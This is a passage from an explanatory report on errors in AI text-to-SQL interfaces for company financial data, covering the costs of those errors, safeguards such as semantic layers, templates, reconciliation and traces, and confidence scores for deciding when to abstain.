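None of these surveys identifies a company that acted on a wrong figure from an AI interface. In one confirmed case of AI errors in a published document, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* says an AI model had introduced inaccuracies, and quotes the government's statement that some footnotes and references were incorrect. The confirmed errors were therefore not in ledger figures.

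The case came to light after media reports questioned the citations. Any reader of a public report can discover that a reference doesn't exist, but only someone with access to the ledger can check a revenue figure in a board paper. Almost half of the investors in Workiva's survey said they actively look for AI errors in company disclosures, according to FM magazine, but investors can't rerun a company's query to check the result.

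To confirm an incident involving a ledger figure, someone has to establish that the figure was wrong, that an AI interface produced it, and that people relied on it. Errors are difficult to establish when the figure is plausible. Tracing the figure to the interface may be impossible if the user pasted it into a spreadsheet and no one kept the query. Asking the question again doesn't settle where the figure came from, because the interface may give a different answer.

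Even the people involved may disagree about whether the wrong figure caused the decision. A board that expanded a sales campaign after reading about 13.5% growth may have had other reasons. If the accountants later find that revenue was 940,000, they can correct the next report with a note about intercompany sales, and nobody outside the company would learn that a language model had written the query. A low number of public cases would therefore be poor evidence that such errors are rare.

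### The cost of errors and of checking

Surveys about the cost of bad data don't separate AI errors from other kinds, so the losses they report could come from companies that don't use AI at all. In one by the enterprise-software provider OneStream, 47% of executives said they had made a material business decision in the past year based on inaccurate, incomplete or outdated financial data, according to AlbanyCEO's *Companies Are Scaling AI on Data They Don't Trust, New Study Finds* (2026). More than 70% estimated that bad data cost their organisation $500,000 or more, and 37% put the cost above $1 million, CFO Dive reports.

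Checking also costs money, even when the answer is right. The finance leaders in the Datarails survey said their teams spend an average of 26% of the working day verifying or correcting AI output. In a team of ten, that equals 2.6 full-time staff. TechFinitive's *Sage study shows finance teams lose 13 hours a week* reports a similar figure, with people spending nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI output. That figure comes from a survey of more than 2,000 senior finance leaders that the research firm IDC conducted for the accounting-software company Sage.

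Whether this time is well spent depends on what a missed error would have cost. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, put prices on both for Brazilian tax filings. They generated a full year of records for invented companies, planted defects such as duplicated entries and ineligible tax credits, and had AI agents and ordinary rule-based software look for them. The score is an expected loss in Brazilian reais:

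```
expected loss = expected penalties for missed defects
              + 250 × number of false alarms
```

The 250 reais represent the professional time needed to follow up one false alarm. The penalty for a missed defect depends on its type. For defects that need an auditor's judgement, such as an expense in the wrong year, it is the amount involved plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the probability that the tax authority finds the defect. The researchers chose three values for that probability, since they had no data from which to estimate it. For a defect of 40,000 reais, the formula gives:

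| Chance that the authority finds it | Expected cost of missing it | Number of false alarms with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,500 | 14 |
| 15% | 10,500 | 42 |
| 40% | 28,000 | 112 |

In the study's third experiment, the researchers added an AI agent to a strong set of fixed rules and tested the combination on 60 companies whose records included poor-quality scans. The agent found nine defects that the rules had missed but also raised 123 false alarms. The combination cost less than the rules alone for nine companies, more for 45 and the same for six.

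On average the agent still saved 679 reais per company, because a few of its nine discoveries were valuable. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 95 to a saving of 1,609, so the saving could be due to chance. It also depends on the price of a false alarm:

| Across all 60 companies | Reais |
|---|---|
| Penalties avoided by the nine discoveries | About 71,500 |
| Cost of 123 false alarms at 250 each | 30,750 |
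| Net saving | About 40,700 |
| False-alarm price at which the saving disappears | About 581 |

At the researchers' alternative price of 1,500 reais per false alarm, the agent made the result worse by an average of 1,883 reais per company. A benchmark that counted only the defects found would have ranked the agent above the rules at either price.

The model did much better when the researchers used it only to transcribe the scanned pages and gave the text to the same rules. The expected loss then averaged 682 reais per company, compared with 3,835 for the rules plus the agent. Theodoro and Theodoro warn that this result is partly circular, because the rules and the program that planted the defects share a list of keywords.

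They describe all these results as exploratory. Before the third experiment, they had committed to treating its results as exploratory unless their answer-checking software confirmed every planted defect, and it confirmed 121 of 123. Two findings from their earlier experiment also failed to repeat. The agent was told that a rejected finding carried no penalty, which may partly explain the number of false alarms, and nobody checked by hand whether some of those alarms were reasonable. The agent was also looking for defects, not answering a manager's questions, so its error counts don't apply to an interface.

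The method of weighing errors by their consequences does carry over. In the covenant example, a figure that is too high hides a breach, while one that is too low causes a false alarm and some hours of unnecessary work. A benchmark would score both answers as wrong, though the company could lose its loan because of the first.

A company can use the same reasoning to decide which figures to check:

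```
a check pays if:  chance of error × share of errors caught × loss  >  cost of check
```

Suppose a figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check that costs 50 in staff time catches half of the errors. The check is worth making if acting on a wrong figure would cost more than 2,000. An error in a figure mentioned in passing may cost less than that, but an error in one used for a covenant test would almost certainly cost more. When many figures share a definition, the threshold for each is lower because a single check of the definition covers all of them for the same 50.

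## Which safeguards reduce the number of wrong answers?

When every figure in a report depends on one definition of revenue, a company can protect them all by writing down that definition and making the interface use it. Later safeguards restrict the model's queries, test the results, or record the computation for someone to review. Each safeguard reduces unnoticed errors but doesn't eliminate them, and several also make the interface decline questions it could have answered.

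### Written definitions

In a semantic layer, a company's set of business definitions, the entry for revenue could look like this:

```
metric:       net_external_revenue
also called:  revenue, net revenue, net sales
formula:      SUM(credit - debit)
tables:       ledger_lines joined to accounts on account_id
filters:      account_type = 'Revenue'
              status = 2          (posted entries only)
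              intercompany = 0    (outside customers only)
quarter:      fiscal, year starts in April
owner:        financial controller
```

Besides the company's conventions, the entry names the person who decides when the definition should change.

A company can use the entry in two ways. It can put the text in the model's prompt and let the model write the SQL. The model will usually follow the definition, but it can still leave out a filter. Alternatively, the company can use software that enforces the definition. The model then chooses only the metric and the period:

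```
metric:   net_external_revenue
quarter:  2026-Q1
```

The software turns that choice into SQL and always includes the filters. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a strict version in which the model cannot name a table, a column or a join.

*GROUND* (2026) points out that enforcement still depends on the model's judgement to recognise that a term has no definition, or to ask the user what they meant. The model may also choose gross revenue when the user wants net revenue, and the software will then return an accurate figure for the wrong metric.

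### What two vendors found

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* tests definitions that the model only reads. Cube, a company that sells semantic-layer software, published the study in April 2026. Its researchers asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, first with the schema alone and then with the schema plus a document of about 9,000 characters covering formulas, table choices and quirks of the data. They dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory.

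| Model | Schema only | With definitions | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document helped each model far more than switching to another model would have. Many of the gains came from conventions like those in a ledger. For example, models with only the schema often added up daily stock counts and returned totals about 1,000 times too high. Chance may partly explain the few answers that became wrong, because each model answered each question only once per condition.

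Almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Many of these were answers to questions about statistics that the document did not define, such as percentiles, and a few were answers to ambiguously worded questions. The document's author had also seen the data and possibly early versions of the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that someone who had not might have written a less useful document.

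Cube has a commercial interest in the result, but the paper cites similar evidence from elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 60 questions about drug-safety data at Bayer, a document describing the business context raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3%.

dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer, tested the enforced kind. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, report results for 11 questions about an insurance database, each asked 20 times. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, three of the questions needed joins that the semantic layer could not express.

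| Questions | Sonnet 4.6 writes SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex writes SQL | Sonnet 4.6 with semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex with semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer covered | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 that it did not cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after extra modelling | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

In the third row, the semantic layer leads by only eight points, but the two approaches fail differently. When a model wrote its own SQL, about a third of the answers were wrong, typically with a plausible figure. With the semantic layer, the failures were error messages on the three uncovered questions. A sales director who sees an error message knows to ask someone else. But the director would also have gone without answers that GPT-5.3 Codex got right every time by writing SQL.

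The last row shows that adding three tables, with matching definitions, helped both methods. The comparison favors the added tables, though, because dbt Labs had a language model design them to answer these 11 questions, and a company cannot know all of its users' questions in advance.

A model can still choose the wrong metric or period when it uses the semantic layer, so Ganz and Perigaud go too far when they write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". In their preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 87% accuracy on questions that the layer covered.

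In the dbt Labs study, enforcement reduced accuracy to zero on questions outside the definitions. This suggests that enforcement could achieve less than the gains reported in the Cube study, which describes them as a lower bound. The two studies used different data and questions, so their percentages don't show which approach is better.

### Approved templates for recurring questions

Finance staff ask many of the same questions every month, with only the period or the region changed. For these, a company can approve a query once and leave a blank for the part that changes. A template for the revenue query would end like this:

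```
  AND l.status = 2
  AND l.intercompany = 0
  AND l.fiscal_quarter = [quarter];
```

Showing the model a similar solved query is less reliable, because the model can depart from it. In an example from *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025), the model was given a correct query about schools in one county. When asked the same kind of question about another county, it replaced the column for subsidised meals with the one for total enrolment.

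TeCoD first checks whether a new question matches a stored template. If it does, TeCoD forces the model to keep the template's wording and fill in only the blanks. On questions with a matching template, accuracy was almost 90%, compared with about 60% when the model was given solved examples. The researchers tested small open-weight models and used another model to write variants of benchmark questions, which stood in for earlier queries.

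The matching step in TeCoD is a weak point, because a wrong template guarantees a wrong query. The matcher was right 91% of the time. Some of its mistakes are harmless, since a question it wrongly rejects goes to the model as usual.

TeCoD also leaves every constant blank, including codes. In the revenue query, the model would fill in the status, so it could still enter 1 and add up the drafts. A finance team would do better to set the status and intercompany codes in the template and leave only the quarter for the model to fill in.

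Templates could cover a large share of questions. Jivani and colleagues examined the queries that executives at a large bank had requested from its database staff, and estimated that more than half would match an earlier query's template. The bank already had approved queries because its staff had checked each one by hand, but a template made from an unchecked query can repeat that query's mistakes.

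### Rules that decide when to answer

Templates and definitions don't help when the user asks something the data cannot answer. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* describes QueryProof, an agent that uses fixed rules to decide whether to answer at all. The rules consult the semantic layer and the schema:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| "Revenue" matches two defined metrics | Ask which one the user means |
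| The warehouse has no data for the period | Decline |
| The question names a region that isn't on the list of regions | Decline |
| No metric or column matches the concept | Decline |
| The user asks to change or delete data | Refuse |

If the rules allow an answer, a small language model writes the SQL. Before running it, the software looks for unknown or retired columns and for joins that the semantic layer forbids. Afterwards, it checks that the query applied the right period and every filter in the metric's definition, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible. In the example ledger, these checks would catch the retired `ic_flag` column and a missing intercompany filter. They would catch the shipments join, which counts an invoice three times, only if someone had listed it as forbidden.

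The test used 80 questions about invented companies, and half of the questions had no correct figure. The comparison system was a larger model (32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion) with no semantic layer or checks.

| Outcome | QueryProof | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the correct figure | 24 | 16 |
| Returned a wrong figure for an answerable question | 0 | 4 |
| Answered an ambiguous question without asking | 4 | 16 |
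| Answered an unanswerable question | 9 | 13 |
| Returned a query that failed to run | 0 | 16 |
| Correctly asked, declined or refused | 19 | 8 |
| Declined or queried a clear, answerable question | 16 | 4 |
| Declined when it should have asked, or the reverse | 8 | 3 |

Wrong or unwarranted answers made up 13 of QueryProof's 37 returned answers (35.1%), compared with 49 of 65 (75.4%) for the larger model. The larger model's count includes 16 queries that failed to run, which would not have misled anyone. Without them, its share is 33 of 49 (67%). Because QueryProof is cautious, it also gave no figure for 16 of the 40 questions that had one.

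Many answers that pass the checks are still wrong. In earlier rounds, 14 of 86 passing answers were wrong (16.3%), and then 8 of 24 (33.3%). On the final test, every returned answer had passed, and 35.1% were wrong. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, so they cause few false alarms.

The paper acknowledges that one person designed the data, the questions, the rules and the marking. Before the final test, this researcher removed five phrases from QueryProof's list of synonyms that could only have come from the test questions, but knowledge of those questions may also have influenced other design choices. The 80 questions come from only ten basic patterns. When the researcher allowed for this, the range of uncertainty widened to include no improvement in the overall success rate.

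The comparison also doesn't show which part of QueryProof helped. Another system in the test gave the same small model relevant definitions but not the rules. Its share of wrong or unwarranted answers, including failed queries, was 80.6%. This suggests that the rules accounted for much of the improvement, but the researcher did not test this by removing them one at a time.

### Checks during a longer analysis

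An agent that runs many queries can build several steps on an early mistake. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, software that checks each step against what the agent has already observed in the data. If the agent has seen every value in a country column, and all are either "USA" or "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and lists the valid values. If the agent has seen only a sample of rows, RADAR lets the filter through, because the value might appear elsewhere.

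RADAR also flags joins that have no matching condition. In one task, an agent without RADAR tried to place two top-five rankings side by side and produced a table of 25 rows. When a join or filter returns nothing, RADAR reports which values failed to match, and the agent decides whether the empty result makes sense.

Across 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks, silent errors fell from 405 with a leading existing agent to 289 with RADAR. Tasks with no result fell from 84 to 24. When the researchers switched off only RADAR's checks, silent errors rose to 377, so the checks account for much of the improvement. On DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about financial data, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 52.4%, although it fell slightly on the easy questions.

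RADAR was much better at preventing faulty transformations, such as bad joins, than at preventing the choice of the wrong data. Among delivered results, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while scope or selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The example ledger shows why. If the status column used P for posted and D for draft, RADAR could reject a filter for "posted". But it would accept a filter for D, because that value exists, and the query would add up the drafts.

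### Reconciling to a control total

Reconciliation compares a query's result with a control total, whereas the checks described so far test whether the query itself looks right. Accountants have long used reconciliation, and it works even if nobody reads the SQL.

The choice of control total is crucial. A trial balance lists the balance of every account, using posted entries only. In the example ledger, its revenue accounts total 1,090,000, including intercompany sales. The group's closed accounts exclude those sales and show 940,000.

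| Query | Result | Difference from closed accounts | Difference from trial balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 940,000 | 0 | −150,000 |
| Includes drafts | 980,000 | +40,000 | −110,000 |
| Ignores credit notes | 1,000,000 | +60,000 | −90,000 |
| Includes intercompany sales | 1,090,000 | +150,000 | 0 |
| Counts one invoice three times | 1,340,000 | +400,000 | +250,000 |
| Right total, wrong split by region | 940,000 | 0 | −150,000 |

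Checking the totals against the closed accounts catches all four wrong ones. The size of the difference also helps identify the cause, since 40,000 is exactly the value of the drafts. Checking against the trial balance would reject the correct answer and approve the one that includes intercompany sales, so a company that has only the trial balance must first subtract the 150,000 of intercompany sales from it.

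Neither total reveals the error in the last row. If the query assigns 30,000 of northern sales to the southern region, the two regions still add up to 940,000, so the company would need a control total for each region to catch the error. Likewise, if the interface mistakes the fiscal quarter for January to March and someone compares its answer with the accounts for those months, the two figures will match at 960,000.

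A check that allows a 5% difference would miss the error from including the drafts, which makes revenue 4.3% too high. Many questions also have no control total, because the current month's accounts are not yet closed and closed accounts rarely contain figures such as sales to customers who bought twice.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this check to answers about companies' published accounts. Its software checks the period, source, units, arithmetic and definition behind an answer, then accepts it, rejects it or abstains. Where possible, it recalculates the figure from facts and formulas the company has filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

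Checking only the arithmetic would prevent few wrong answers. The researchers used a language model to classify 190 wrong answers by financial agents, and only two (1.1%) came from errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76.3%, and wrong definitions or methods for 16.8%. No human reviewed the classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain.

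FinVerify's performance depended heavily on the available records:

| Test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotals from filed accounts, 600 answers | 1 | 17 | 99.8% |
| Multi-step financial questions, 357 answers | 21 | 65 | 76.7% |

On the multi-step questions, a language model acting as judge accepted 120 wrong answers, and only 56.4% of the answers it accepted were correct. But FinVerify accepted just 69 of the 167 correct answers and rejected or abstained on the rest. The comparison also favours FinVerify because it had filing tables that the judge lacked. The near-perfect result in the first row came from figures that could be checked against filed components and formulas. A company's closed accounts could provide the same kind of evidence for revenue or total costs, but not for most of a manager's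 follow-up questions.

### Traces and execution contracts

A faulty query can still return a correct total, so a company may want to check the computation as well as the result. This requires a trace of how the system produced the answer. Dutta and Moharir propose that a trace should include a query that can be rerun and enough detail for a reviewer to see which tables, filters and assumptions produced the answer. Rerunning the query gives the same result only if the company also keeps a copy of the data as it was at the time.

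They also propose an execution contract, in which the model states what it intends to compute before it writes the query. For first-quarter revenue, the contract could read:

```
measure:   credits minus debits
accounts:  type = Revenue
filters:   status = 2, intercompany = 0
period:    fiscal quarter 2026-Q1
join:      ledger_lines.account_id = accounts.account_id
```

Software can compare the contract with the SQL and block the answer if, for example, the query is missing the intercompany filter. If the model also left the filter out of the contract, the two will match and the software won't block the answer. Comparing the contract with the semantic layer's definition of revenue would catch that mistake.

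In their 100-question test, Dutta and Moharir compared three ways of prompting the model:

| Method | Correct answers | Correct answers whose query failed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| SQL only | 20 | 11 (55.0%) |
| Summary in words, then SQL | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Contract, then SQL | 24 | 11 (45.8%) |

The checker behind the last column compares each query's structure with that of the reference query, so it can flag a valid query that is merely written differently. The column therefore doesn't measure how many correct answers came from wrong queries. With so few correct answers, the 95% interval for the contract method runs from 25.6% to 67.2%, so the study doesn't show that contracts reduce the problem. The study does give companies a reason to inspect queries even when their results match the reference results.

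Stored traces may contain salaries, customer names or other sensitive data, so they need the same access controls as the ledger.

### Review by people and by other models

Many companies rely on a person to check a sample of answers. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested how many failures such spot checks miss, using 72 cases from two supply-chain agents at Amazon. Reviewers missed 9 of the 33 failures, or 27%. The paper's introduction gives the rate as 12.5%, which is wrong because it counts all 72 cases as failures.

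Even 27% may be too low, because the researchers found the nine cases only when automated checkers flagged them. Any failure that both the reviewers and the checkers missed would still count as a success. However, five of the nine were queries that returned the correct results despite a faulty filter. In the other four, the agent misread a forecasting measure and described a biased forecast as well calibrated. The reviewer did not know the measure and accepted the explanation.

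The researchers then compared automated checkers on the same cases:

| Checker | Failures caught, of 33 | Good cases wrongly flagged, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the full trace | 30 | 4 |
| Language model that reads mainly the answer text | 29 | 19 |
| Fixed text-matching rules | 33 | 39 |

The text-matching rules flagged every case, so they could not separate failures from correct answers. Giving the checker access to the trace greatly reduced false alarms but barely changed the number of failures caught. The checker recognised the faulty filter because it also had written instructions about correct queries for these databases.

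False alarms could still outnumber real errors in everyday use. If an interface gave 1,000 answers and 50 were wrong, a checker with the rates in the first row would flag about 45 of the wrong answers and 97 of the correct ones. Its verdicts were also inconsistent, with five repetitions giving the same pass-or-fail result in only 82% of cases on average across three judging models. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using such checkers to find patterns of error during development, and advise against using them to approve software releases automatically.

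Trace-based checks are useful for finding unexpected errors. On newly generated test questions, the trace-based checker exposed a fault in how one agent extracted the last letter of a product code. The database returned an empty string instead of an error message, so the query found no rows and the agent reported that there was no data.

### What each safeguard catches, misses and costs

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Upkeep |
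|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions the model reads | Unwritten conventions and unexplained codes | Definitions the model ignores; undefined terms | Someone has to update entries as accounts and columns change |
| Definitions software enforces | Wrong joins, filters and formulas for defined metrics | Wrong choice of metric or period | As above, plus modelling work for new kinds of question |
| Query templates | Variation in recurring questions | Wrong matches; wrong values in the blanks | Approval, and retesting when the schema changes |
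| QueryProof's rules and checks | Ambiguous terms, missing data, missing required filters | Many questions that it should decline | Lists of synonyms, retired columns and forbidden joins |
| RADAR's checks | Invalid filter values, joins without a condition | Valid values with the wrong meaning | Low, since the checks use the data itself |
| Control totals | Errors that change a known total | Wrong splits; questions with no known total | New totals after each close |
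| Traces and contracts | Differences between plan, query and answer | Mistakes in the plan itself | Secure storage and reviewers' time |
| Review by people or models | Errors the reviewer knows how to recognise | Unfamiliar measures and plausible filters | Time for every answer and every false alarm |

The main expense is staff time rather than computing. RADAR's model calls cost about one cent per task on one benchmark, but someone has to be responsible for a semantic layer for as long as the company uses it.

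Several of these safeguards also depend on the same definition. Suppose the controller forgets the intercompany filter when writing the entry for revenue. Software that enforces the entry will return 1,090,000 every time, as will a template copied from the entry. QueryProof's checks will pass because the query applied every filter in the definition, and a contract based on the entry will match the SQL. The result will also match the trial balance. Comparing it with the closed accounts would reveal the 150,000 difference, unless whoever prepared those accounts took the revenue figure from the semantic layer.

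## Can the system tell when its own answer is likely to be wrong?

Most of a manager's follow-up questions have no control total to check the answer against. An interface could still protect the user by estimating how likely each answer is to be right and withholding the doubtful ones. Current methods are moderately good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they miss many errors, and some withhold a large share of correct answers.

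### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the question to a person. Suppose an interface receives 1,000 questions, answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, is 35 out of 700, or 5%. A company needs both numbers because an interface can often lower its selective risk just by answering fewer questions.

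Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, so an error of 0.30 means the scores are off by 30 percentage points on average.

A calibrated score can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 80% of answers are right and every answer gets a score of 80%, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. Researchers therefore also measure how well a score ranks answers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

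Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If answers with a score of 95% are right 70% of the time on test questions, software can replace 95% with 70%. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't fix a poor ranking. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) used standard adjustments to cut one model's calibration error from 0.315 to below 0.05, but the AUROC stayed at 0.518.

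### When is an answer worth giving?

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *C* the cost of a wrong answer, and *a* the cost of abstaining, such as the time an analyst needs to find the figure. Giving the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, so the interface should answer only when:

```
(1 - p) × C < a,   which means   p > 1 - a/C
```

If a wrong answer costs 5,000 and abstaining costs 50, the system should answer only when *p*, its estimated probability of being right, is at least 99%. For a casual question where a mistake would cost 200, the threshold is 75%. This rule assumes that a correct answer costs nothing and that *p* is calibrated. If answers with a score of 99% are right only 97% of the time, each one costs 150 on average in the first case, three times as much as abstaining.

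If each mistake costs 5,000, the interface in the example costs more than declining every question would. Its 35 wrong answers cost 175,000 and its 300 abstentions cost 15,000, for a total of 190,000. Declining all 1,000 questions would have cost 50,000.

A threshold of 99% is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the error rate above the threshold is at most 1%, a company would need 299 test answers above it, all correct.

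### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its query, or to give the query back and ask whether it is correct. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes such stated confidence as easy to obtain but often poorly calibrated. Voss asked five models 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables, which the models read directly instead of writing SQL. Their average stated confidence ranged from 88.9% to 99.5%, but their accuracy was only 65.5% to 76.2%. GPT-4o was the most confident, and its scores ranked answers barely better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were much more useful, with an AUROC of 0.812.

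Asking the model to review its work before rating its confidence may not help. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026), GPT-4o-mini checked its queries and revised them if necessary. It then gave a confidence of at least 90% for 99% of the queries, but fewer than half of those were right.

Another source is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes the query. Suppose a short revenue query has 20 tokens. The model assigns 99% to 19 of them but only 55% to the status code, with most of the rest going to the wrong code. The score for the whole query depends heavily on how the software combines these numbers:

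| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 20 tokens | 97% |
| Product of all 20 tokens | 45% |
| Lowest single token | 55% |
| Average of the four most important tokens, including the code | 88% |

Averaging the probabilities of all tokens hides the doubtful code, while multiplying them penalises long queries even if every token is nearly certain. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) therefore ignore tokens that don't affect the result, such as optional keywords. They also add the probabilities of equivalent spellings, such as "SELECT" and "select". Their method works only if the model's provider discloses token probabilities. In Richardson's study, these were available for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's.

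Measuring agreement does not require this access. The software has the model generate several queries, with some randomness so that they can differ, then runs them and groups those that return the same result. If four out of five queries return 940,000 and one returns 1,090,000, then 940,000 gets a score of 80%. When running several queries is too slow or expensive, the software can instead compare their text, or the tables and columns they use. Voss's variant gives the model the same table in four file formats and checks whether the answer changes.

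Software can also check the query's structure and result for signs of error. Richardson found that whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance. The number of joins also made little difference, but accuracy was only 27.7% on questions that required arithmetic, such as ratios, compared with 45.1% overall. The usefulness of an empty result as a warning varies by dataset. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) reports that answers based on an empty result were right at most 6.5% of the time on BIRD, but 73% of the time on Spider.

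An agent leaves more evidence because it works in several steps. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called Sentinel that reads the agent's reasoning, queries, results and error messages. Two small classifiers, trained on transcripts of earlier runs, estimate whether the database can answer the question and whether the agent's answer will be right. Sentinel can refuse a question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway through, or withhold the final answer.

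For the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the AUROC for predicting correctness rose from 0.742 with only the question to 0.898 after a single step. For GPT-4o, it rose only from 0.705 to 0.762 by the end of the run. GPT-4o's failed runs looked much like its successful ones, whereas the weakest agents were easy to monitor because their transcripts were full of error messages. Song and colleagues warn that this signal may fade as agents improve.

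### Which methods work best?

Two of the studies tested queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote for BIRD questions, so their AUROC figures are fairly comparable.

| Method | Needs token probabilities? | Entezari Maleki and colleagues | Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.584 | 0.637, after a revision |
| Agreement between results | No | 0.763 | 0.613 |
| Agreement between query texts | No | 0.738 | 0.675 |
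| Average token probability | Yes | 0.752 | 0.669 |
| Token probability adjusted for SQL | Yes | 0.831 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | No | Not tested | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude as joint judges | For GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.822 |

The system's stated confidence was a poor predictor of wrong answers in both studies. For a company without access to token probabilities, the practical options are to check whether several answers agree or to have a second model judge the query. Combining judge models from two providers helped because they made different mistakes. After adjustment, the combined score had a calibration error of only 0.03.

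Findings differ on how well agreement between results identifies wrong answers, perhaps because Richardson used only 800 of BIRD's questions and different prompts. A company therefore can't assume that the best method in a published comparison will be best on its own ledger. In Voss's tests on 836 harder questions about tables, methods based on agreement had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86, compared with 0.42 to 0.76 for methods that asked the model about its own answer.

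Even the better confidence scores leave many errors. When Richardson combined all his signals and set a target selective risk of at most 30%, the system answered 27% of the test questions, with an actual risk of 24%. With a target of 20%, coverage fell to 9% and the risk was 14%. The model that wrote the queries was right only 45% of the time. A stronger model would allow higher coverage, but the underlying system's accuracy always limits how many questions it can answer at a given risk. Kensho's FLINT got 31% of the company-financials questions wrong, so even a perfect confidence score would have to withhold about 30% of its answers to bring selective risk down to 1%.

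### Complicated scores that did worse than simple ones

Venkat and Anjali work for Numberz.ai, whose product scores every answer and, depending on the score, shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it. The original score combined agreement among five answers with several checks, using weights the company had chosen by judgement. When the researchers tested the score on BIRD, using GPT-5.1, it withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers but also 35.7% of the correct ones.

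The main cause was a penalty for unsupported claims, which applied even to remarks that had nothing to do with the figure. The researchers wrote a new rule, based mainly on agreement, and fixed it before generating any answers to Spider questions:

| Score on Spider | AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.566 | 49.0% | 54.8% |
| New rule | 0.725 | 8.8% | 35.6% |
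| Agreement alone | 0.749 | 3.7% | 35.6% |

The last two rows are too close to rank, since only 73 of the 983 answers were wrong. Averaging agreement and a judge's estimate did better still, with an AUROC of 0.837. A language model decided which answers counted as correct, and people checked only ten of those decisions.

The same study shows why a company should be wary of tests with planted errors. When Venkat and Anjali inserted non-existent tables, faulty joins or wrong numbers into correct answers, the original score caught every error. It did far worse on the model's own mistakes.

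A learned score can also perform worse than a simple rule. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* compares two ways of scoring the 37 answers, 13 of them unwarranted, that QueryProof returned in its final test. One is a heuristic whose weights the researcher set by hand. During development, it gave most answers the same score because every answer QueryProof returned had already passed the checks the score was based on. The researcher replaced it with a statistical model trained on the number of joins, query length, the number of repair attempts and the number of problems found.

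The researcher compared the learned model with the heuristic by ranking the answers from most to least confident and measuring the average selective risk as coverage increased. The learned model averaged 0.436 and the heuristic 0.164, where lower is better. The learned model did worse than a random order, which would average about 0.35. Its calibration error was also higher than the heuristic's, at 0.337 compared with 0.189.

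The learned model's training data included only questions that the database could answer clearly, and for those questions, short queries with few joins were more likely to be right. But a query for an unanswerable question can also be short and simple. The result may partly reflect chance, since the test had only 37 answers. Still, a company that trains such a model should include questions that it wants the interface to decline.

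### TrustSQL's penalty for wrong answers

Ordinary execution accuracy gives an abstention and a wrong answer the same score of zero. TrustSQL, a benchmark from 2024 that includes unanswerable questions, uses a score that penalises wrong answers. Song and colleagues set out the points as follows:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Abstention on an unanswerable question | +1 |
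| Abstention on an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question | −λ |

The user of the benchmark chooses the penalty λ (lambda) to reflect how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable and the interface declines all of them. It earns 665 points for correct answers and 100 for correct abstentions, and loses 35λ. The average score per question is then:

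| Penalty λ | Interface | Declining every question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
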